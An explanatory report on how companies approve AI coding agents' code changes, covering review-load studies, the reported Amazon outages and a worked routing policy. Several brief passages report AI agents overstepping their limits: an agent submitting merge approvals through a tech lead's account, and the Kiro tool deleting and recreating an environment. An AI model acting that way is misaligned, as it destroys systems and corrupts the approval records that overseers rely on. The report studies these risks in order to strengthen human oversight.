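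DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Because this comparison holds processes constant, it can't show whether a stricter approval process would help.

Google Cloud (2025), DORA's owner, attributes the instability more to the number of changes than to who wrote them. It says more changes lead to more instability unless a company has strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. If that is right, a company that doubled its output by hiring engineers would have much the same problem, and better tests would help more than a special approval route for AI-written code.

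### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study by He and colleagues used company records instead of survey answers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month.

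The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled and review changed as a result.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

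The typical reviewer left comments in about as many reviews a month as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. A good change may need no comment, but reviewers who suddenly have twice the work probably read less of it.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this and similar results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

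After the mandate, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom labelled a revert as AI-written. The study doesn't directly measure how often AI-written changes needed reverting, so this result doesn't show that they needed it less often.

The company-wide figures do allow a rough upper limit, however. Let r be the share of changes that engineers reverted before AI use spread. Let a and h be the shares they reverted in April 2026 among AI-labelled changes and all others. If the overall share had not risen and 90 per cent of changes had the label, then:

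0.9a + 0.1h ≤ r, so a ≤ r ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11r

Engineers reverted AI-labelled changes at most about 11 per cent more often than they had reverted changes before, even if all the changes they reverted were AI-labelled. This assumes that each revert undoes one recent change and that engineers revert changes as quickly as they used to.

The second assumption is doubtful, because a developer with an agent may find it easier to repair a fault than to undo the change. He and colleagues estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. After an AI-labelled change, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These similar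 increases seem to reflect busy developers more than faulty code, though the comparison would miss faults that a colleague repaired.

The study has no data on incidents either. A change that stops checkout for six hours and one that misplaces a button each count as one revert, or as none if somebody fixes the problem without reverting the change. The revert rate fell, but the number of reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40 per cent, so the people who run the service had more bad changes to deal with.

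The finding is mildly encouraging for approval, because reverts didn't surge when the company roughly halved the share of changes that got written human comments. But AI reviewers took over much of the work at the same time, so the study can't show whether they made up for the lost human review or whether that review had prevented few reverts.

### Who reviews agents' changes elsewhere

Records from other organisations suggest that the contributor matters as much as the tool. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with traceable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

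The gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for most of it. The review rate among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, fell below 30 per cent. It was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so this group already skipped review more often than others. A rule aimed at people who merge many unreviewed changes would address this problem more directly than a rule aimed at AI.

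*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that about two thirds of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved the AI-assisted changes of contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, though the former may need scrutiny most. When people wrote changes without AI, projects approved core members' changes faster and with less scrutiny.

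Approval speed is a poor guide to risk, though. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, and suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Neither result shows which changes later failed.

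To find out whether agents' changes are riskier than engineers', a company would need to compare how often each cause incidents, using changes of similar size to the same systems. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to this comparison, but it measures reverts, not incidents.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The incidents led to the best-known dispute so far over approval of AI-written changes, but much of the evidence is in internal documents that only journalists have seen.

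The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed sign-off from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted change. Other outlets repeated this as settled policy, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

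Amazon denied this, saying that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). But the newspaper had seen two versions of the briefing document, and according to Roytburg somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

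Business Insider then reported figures from other internal documents, which NDTV summarised:

| Outage | Reported damage | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Partly Q, Amazon's AI assistant |
| 5 March | 6.3 million lost orders | A production change made outside the formal documentation and approval process |

The first is probably the incident that Amazon attributes to the outdated wiki. Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the second. If the report is right, that change never went through the approval process. As at Swedbank, an extra approver would have made no difference unless the company had also prevented people from bypassing approval.

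According to the same documents, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to use a documentation and approval tool as well as automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop.

Amazon's denial and the reported reset can both be true. The company denied introducing new approval rules for engineers working with AI, while the reset applied to certain systems regardless of who or what wrote the change. Managers may have drafted a rule based on who or what wrote a change and then adopted one based on which systems it affects, but the published accounts don't establish that.

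A rule for AI-written code would also have missed the one incident in which Amazon admits that AI played a part, because a person acted on the AI's advice. The difference between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice matters for an approval policy, because a company can require a second reviewer for a change but can't easily find out where the author got the idea. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon, mocked the company for drawing that distinction.

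The case is poor evidence on whether AI-assisted changes fail more often. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that they do, but it has released no data that outsiders could check (The Register, *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble.

If the reset began in March, it ended in June. It is unclear whether Amazon then dropped the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with the longer-term safeguards that Treadwell had promised, so no public result shows whether the extra friction prevented outages. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that urged them to learn AI tools quickly but said the company should judge them by long-term outcomes. The memo describes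 counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed measures, mainly because they are disconnected from what matters, and says that using them as targets could do harm, for example by making code more complex.

### Does DORA's advice on approval still apply?

DORA's surveys linked approval from outside the team to slower delivery but not to fewer failures, and DORA recommended peer review instead. The surveys date from 2014 to 2019, when people wrote nearly all the code.

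Agents make the argument about delay stronger. If they double the output of the retailer's payments team, each release after a fortnightly meeting will contain 20 changes instead of 10, with 190 pairs of changes that could interact badly instead of 45.

DORA's comparison of boards with peer review is less reliable. The reviewers in its surveys had time to read their colleagues' work and usually knew the code. If reviewers now approve most changes without reading them closely, the old surveys can't show that peer review is still as safe as a board, and it might now be less safe.

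That wouldn't make the board better, since its members rarely read code. Engineers prepare more carefully when they expect questions from the board, and agents may weaken that benefit. An agent can fill in a request form with a specific, plausible rollback plan in seconds, and an engineer may submit it without noticing that undoing her database change would lose a day's payments. To keep the benefit, the board could ask her to demonstrate the rollback on a test system.

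Adding reviewers to every AI-written change would quickly overload the people who can review them. Suppose the payments team can properly review 30 changes a day. It used to produce 20 a day and now produces 40, 36 of them written by agents. With one reviewer per change, the backlog grows by ten changes a day. With two reviewers for each of the agents' changes, the team needs 76 reviews a day (36 × 2 + 4), more than twice what it can do. The likely result is more silent approvals, even though each of the agents' changes would have two approvers.

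If only the five changes a day that could stop payments must have a second reviewer, they use ten reviews and leave 20 for the other 35 changes. The remaining 15 would have to wait or go ahead on automated checks alone. The team therefore has to decide which changes can safely go without human review, and knowing that an agent wrote a change is little help, because agents write nearly all of them.

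## Routing agent changes by class: a worked policy

ITIL's three classes can work for coding agents' pull requests, provided the agent doesn't choose the class. The policy proposed below combines these classes with rules that several software companies have published, and nobody has tested the combination.

The policy sorts each change by consequence (how much damage a failure could do), reversibility (how quickly and completely the team could undo it) and novelty (how often the same agent has made this kind of change to this system). A change must do well on all three to count as standard. Adding them into a single score would be a mistake, because a change that could open customers' accounts to strangers might then qualify just by being familiar and easy to reverse.

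### The routing rule

The deployment pipeline applies these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If the change would end or contain an open incident, it is an emergency change.
2. If it matches a template that engineers have approved and touches no protected file, it is a standard change.
3. Otherwise, it is a normal change.

Protected files are those that control logins, permissions, payments, database schemas, infrastructure and monitoring. They also include the policy itself and the agents' instructions.

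| | Standard | Normal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | An approved template, a rehearsed rollback, a current record of clean runs and a named engineer who is responsible for the system | Any change that fits neither of the other classes | An open incident that the change would end or contain |
| Change authority | The template's owner, once, in advance | One engineer who neither prompted the agent nor wrote the request; for protected files, also an engineer from another team | The engineer on call, with a second engineer's review the next working day |
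| Automated checks | Tests, a security scan, an AI review with no unresolved findings and a search of the change schedule for clashes | The same, plus a trial of the rollback if the change alters data | A build, tests of the affected service and a block on destructive commands |
| Release | To 1 per cent of customers, then 10, then all, with automatic rollback | In the same stages, while an engineer watches | Rollbacks for everyone at once; new code in stages if the outage allows |
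| What moves it up | A failed check, a protected file or an engineer's doubt makes it a normal change | An effect that nobody can undo adds approval by the head of the affected business | A step that nobody can undo adds approval by a director |

An agent's description could make a risky change sound routine, so the pipeline should sort changes by the files they alter. Engineers shouldn't choose the class either, a principle that Stark (2026) describes in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. The policy should be a file on the main branch, so that a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it.

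An AI classifier is useful as a second check if it can only raise a change's class. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a classifier at the web-hosting company Vercel that rates a change low-risk unless it finds evidence of risk in the code. It rated 92 per cent of security changes high-risk and the other 8 per cent low-risk. Vercel catches some of these with fixed rules that require a person to review any change to 100 or more files or to files with designated owners. The proposed policy reverses Vercel's default by sending any change that no template covers to a person.

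Each agent also needs its own account. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, summarises a paper by the technical lead of a financial start-up, Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that required a second person, 71 rested only on approvals that a coding agent had submitted through his account. GitHub recorded all of these approvals as his. He had kept no record of which ones he had decided himself, so he couldn't tell them apart afterwards either.

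The policy must also specify whose approval counts. *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) reports that since September 2026, an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, can satisfy a rule that requires approval. A rule that requires "one approval" may therefore no longer guarantee that a person has looked at the change.

### A dependency update, a refactor and a change to permissions

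Suppose an agent updates the library that formats dates on the retailer's website from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2. A library is code that other people publish for reuse. A change in the last number normally means a small fix. The agent can fill in only the library's name and that last number in the template. The pipeline confirms that nothing else has changed, runs the checks and releases the update in stages, without anyone's approval.

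The template could also require a one-week wait after each new version appears, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in a popular library and other users may find it before the retailer installs it. A jump to version 5 would be a normal change, because a new first number usually means that existing programs may break. Adding a library that the retailer has never used would also be a normal change.

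A refactor reorganises code without altering what the program does. An agent might split a long routine that calculates delivery charges into a dozen short ones, with every test still passing. Vercel's classifier treats refactors as low-risk. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a stricter approach at the messaging company Customer.io, where passing tests increase confidence in a change but don't lower its complexity rating. The proposed policy makes this refactor a normal change with one approver.

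Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they prove less if the agent edited them in the same pull request. A stronger check is to run the old and new routines on last month's orders and compare the charges. The approver can then concentrate on whether the new code will be easier to maintain, since no test fails just because the same calculation now exists in two places. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study in which agents' code added more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) than people's code did.

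A mechanical refactor, such as renaming a function everywhere with a fixed script, could be a standard change. Adams and colleagues report that Meta approves such scripts once, and that an AI reviewer doesn't have to read each change they produce.

Even a tiny change to login permissions can need the most scrutiny. Say an agent adds one line that lets customer-support staff see shoppers' saved addresses. An engineer can delete the line in a minute, but staff may already have read the addresses. The file is protected, so two engineers must approve the change, one of them from another team. One approver should log in to a test system as a support worker and then as a shopper to confirm what each can see. The release goes first to a few support staff, while the engineers watch the access log.

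That practical test matters because approval alone is weak protection. During Vercel's trial, one change to how the site redirected visitors caused an incident and was rolled back. The classifier had rated the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

A list of protected files will also miss some changes to permissions. If an agent edits the order-history page and removes the filter that limits it to the shopper's own orders, the page will expose other people's orders even though the login code hasn't changed. An AI classifier that reads the whole change might notice this.

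### What an agent may do during an outage

Checkout starts failing at two in the morning, shortly after a release. The engineer on call needs a few minutes to wake up and log in, and an agent can do useful work before she approves anything. AWS recommends sorting agents' actions into three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve) by their impact and reversibility. For this outage, the tiers could be:

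| Permission | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent may act alone | Read logs, compare recent changes, reproduce the fault on a test system, write a fix and open a pull request |
| The agent may act, but must notify the engineer at once | Halt a release in progress; switch off a feature or restore the previous version, if the team has approved and rehearsed that exact step |
| A person must approve first | Release new code, alter or delete data, change permissions, delete or rebuild a system, switch off monitoring |

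Restoring the previous version belongs in the middle tier only if it returns the service to its earlier state. After a schema change, the old program may not be able to read the newest payments, so the template should exclude releases that altered data. The bottom tier would have covered what the Kiro tool did in the AWS outage of December 2025, when it deleted and recreated an environment.

An approval given at two in the morning may be a weak safeguard. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic sells the tool and published the result, and paid testers may take less care than engineers responsible for the service. But Anthropic also found that developers approve 97 per cent of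 the tool's requests in ordinary use, which suggests that many have stopped reading them.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-risk actions such as changes to production systems. The sensible policy is to have software block destructive commands and to send the engineer one request that explains what will change, which customers it will affect and how to undo it.

### How much reviewing time the policy saves

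Reviewers at the Royal Bank of Canada spent about 40 person-minutes on each change request. If a company's reviewers take as long, the weekly load is:

hours = changes × (1 − standard share) × 40 ÷ 60

| Changes a week | Share that are standard | Changes that people approve | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 667 |
| 2,090 | 0% | 2,090 | 1,393 |
| 2,090 | 52% | 1,003 | 669 |
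| 2,090 | 70% | 627 | 418 |

The figure of 2,090 assumes the growth in pull requests per developer that He and colleagues measured. With that growth, about 52 per cent of changes must qualify as standard to keep the load where it was. If 70 per cent qualify, the load falls to 418 hours, or about 12 people working 35 hours a week, compared with 40 people if every change needs approval.

The 70 per cent is an assumption, and a company may not reach it. Vercel merged 58 per cent of pull requests without a human reviewer, and Customer.io's system approved over 60 per cent. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports about 19 per cent at Intercom, which makes customer-service software. At that share, 2,090 changes would still need about 1,129 hours.

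The calculation also assumes that every change takes equally long to review, but the easy ones leave the queue first. If the remaining 627 took an hour each, review would take 627 hours, only slightly less than before the growth.

### What a wrong label costs

At 70 per cent, 1,463 changes a week go ahead without individual approval. Let f be the chance that one of them fails, c the share of failures that a reviewer would have caught, and H the cost of a failure in person-hours, with lost sales converted at the same rate. Reviewing these changes is worthwhile if:

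f × c × H > 40 minutes

The next table assumes that reviewers would catch half of the failures.

| Failure rate without review | Failures a week | Failures that review would prevent | Review is worthwhile if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 667 hours |
| 1% | 14.6 | 7.3 | 133 hours |
| 2.4% | 35.1 | 17.6 | 56 hours |

The bottom row uses the failure rate for all changes at ING, where the changes that the preferred risk model did not flag seemed no safer than average. A company that sorted its changes that badly would have about 12 times as many failures as one whose standard changes failed 0.2 per cent of the time.

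A few mislabelled changes can cause a large share of the failures. Suppose 73 of the 1,463 changes (5 per cent) should have been classed as normal and fail 3.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as major changes at the UK financial firms. The other 1,390 fail 0.2 per cent of the time. Each group then causes about 2.8 failures a week, so the mislabelled 5 per cent cause half the failures.

Reviewing all 1,463 changes would take 975 hours and prevent about 2.8 failures. Reviewing only the 73 would take 49 hours and prevent 1.4. Improving the templates and the list of protected files is therefore likely to prevent more failures than spending the same time reading correctly labelled changes.

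### When an agent's record expires

An agent's clean runs are evidence only about the combination of model, instructions and tools used in them. Asked to update a library, a new model might also tidy up the code around it, and a new instruction to "fix any warnings" could have the same effect. Access to the live database can make the agent's mistakes more harmful even if they are no more frequent. The pipeline should therefore record the version of all three with each run, and send the template's changes through the normal route when any of them changes.

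Some companies already treat these updates as significant. At Ona, replacing the model that reviews pull requests counts as a material change to the policy and needs approval from the head of product design and engineering. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by Anthropic, reports that the team building the coding agent Claude Code treats edits to the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) as sensitive changes that need a person's approval.

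When a template's qualification expires, it needs about 300 clean runs to show again that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. At 50 runs a week, that takes six weeks. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the template would qualify for only two or three weeks at a time.

The retailer could shorten the wait by having the new model redo 300 past changes on a test system and comparing the results with those that engineers accepted. This is weaker evidence than live runs, but it would reveal whether the new model edits files that the old one left alone. The retailer could also have the agent write a script for repeated changes, which people approve once. The script would then make those changes the same way even after the model is replaced.

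Meta checks the record of each runbook, a stored prompt for one kind of change. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have released a minimum number of changes, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts and few rejections by people. The rolling window drops old evidence gradually, so when a new model replaces an old one, the old model's changes can count in the new model's favor for weeks unless Meta also resets the window.

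Automatic approval also removes the evidence that justified it. Once a type of change merges automatically, nobody approves or rejects it, so its approval rate stops being informative. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, raises this problem in *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026). It plans to have people review a sample of these changes and suggests returning a whole type to full review from time to time.

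For the retailer, a random 5 per cent sample would be 73 standard changes a week, which would take about 49 hours to review. If reviewers found no wrong labels in four weeks, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of its standard changes were wrongly labelled. Reviewers should see the sampled changes before release and mixed in with normal changes, because they may read less carefully if they know the pipeline has already passed a change.

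Gradual release limits the damage from faults that the checks miss. If the retailer takes 60,000 orders an hour and a bad update breaks checkout completely, it loses 10,000 orders in ten minutes. If only 1 per cent of customers have the update, it loses 100. But a fault that breaks one order in 200 would have a 61 per cent chance of causing no failures among those 100 orders, so the 10 per cent stage has to last long enough to catch it. If an update shows someone's address to a stranger, rolling it back does not undo the disclosure.

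Meta adds a delay before release, during which a person can still reject the change, and caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. The cap helps limit how many times an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone notices the first instance.

### What companies have reported

Several companies now let AI systems approve pull requests, and some have published results.

| Source and company | Volume | Reported failures |
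|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, Meta | 535,290 changes reviewed automatically, 331,720 of them released | Reverts at one third of the rate of other changes, and incidents at one fiftieth |
| Phamous and colleagues, Vercel | 671 low-risk changes merged without review | No reverts, compared with 2 among 513 reviewed low-risk changes |
| Bates, Customer.io | Over 500 AI-approved changes in three months | No production incidents |
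| Intercom | 497 changes written and approved by AI in four weeks | No reverts in an earlier pilot of over 100 |
| Stark, Ona | 4,149 merged in four weeks, an unstated share of them AI-approved | None given |
| @IT, Anthropic's Claude Code team | Merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026 | The share reverted fell by over 40 per cent |

Vercel's result is the most informative of the smaller ones because it includes a comparison. With no reverts among 671 changes, the true revert rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. But the 513 reviewed changes are 43 per cent of the total, the same as the share of low-risk changes for which Vercel says engineers still chose to get a review. If they asked for one when they felt unsure, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, and the comparison makes automatic approval look better than it should.

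The other clean records are weaker evidence than they seem. A true revert rate of 3 per cent could still produce no reverts in 100 changes, and that is higher than Vercel's usual rate for all its changes (1.7 per cent). Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written backend code and 5.39 per cent of human-written code. These figures compare who wrote the code, not who approved it, and the agents may have had easier work.

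Anthropic's percentages don't show whether customers saw fewer problems. If merged pull requests doubled and the share reverted fell by 40 per cent, the number of reverts rose by a fifth. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked the figures. Anthropic, Ona and Vercel all sell tools for this kind of work.

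Meta's sample is by far the largest. The gap between its revert and incident rates suggests that the system avoids serious harm much better than it avoids changes that somebody later wants to undo. Meta relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they report only combined failure rates, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the threshold was relaxed.

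The published policies agree more on what to exclude from automation than on how much to automate. Ona and Vercel send authentication changes to people, and Customer.io raises the risk rating of anything that affects security. Anthropic's Claude Code team requires no human approval for low-risk changes, one for medium-risk changes and two for the riskiest, much as the proposed policy does. The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. The proposed policy is stricter because it never counts the person who prompted the agent as an approver.

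Ona lets AI approve code but requires a person to merge it. Median lead time still fell by 74 per cent, from 4.1 hours to 1.1, so most of the delay had come from waiting for approval. However, Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time.

Anthropic now sells a version of its approach as Claude Ship, which separates the agent that repairs a pull request from the one that approves it. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security flaws. The company advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The retailer should also start in this mode and compare the classes the pipeline would have assigned with those the retailer's engineers would have chosen.

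Regulated companies would have fewer standard changes. ING requires a person to be involved in every approval, and Meta excludes code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley from automatic approval. Intercom says it consulted its auditor before expanding its system, which reduces the risk of finding out later that the records don't satisfy an audit.

### Signs that the policy is failing

Before it starts, the retailer should decide what would make it stop. Vercel planned to end its trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1 per cent, three times the usual rate. That limit is too loose for low-risk changes. Engineers reverted only 0.39 per cent of the reviewed ones, so the rate could have risen twelvefold without reaching the limit. Vercel's separate 1 per cent limit for unreviewed changes is more useful.

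If standard changes normally fail 0.2 per cent of the time, the retailer should expect about three failures a week among its 1,463 standard changes. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one week in 100, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for suspending automatic approval altogether. A single incident should be enough to suspend the template that caused it. The weekly failure count should include bug fixes that repair a recent standard change, as well as reverts.

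Other measures would show whether the sorting is failing. If more than 1 or 2 per cent of the standard changes in the weekly sample belonged in the normal class, the templates are too broad. A growing share of emergency changes, or any change on the live system without a matching record, suggests that people are getting around the policy.

The normal class needs testing too. Before Vercel changed its process, people had approved over half of its pull requests without a comment. Afterwards, reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2 per cent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 per cent, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. If the retailer sees no such improvement, its reviewers may not be spending the time they saved on high-risk changes. The retailer could check directly by planting known faults in a few pull requests each month, blocking their release,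 and counting how many faults the human and AI reviewers find.
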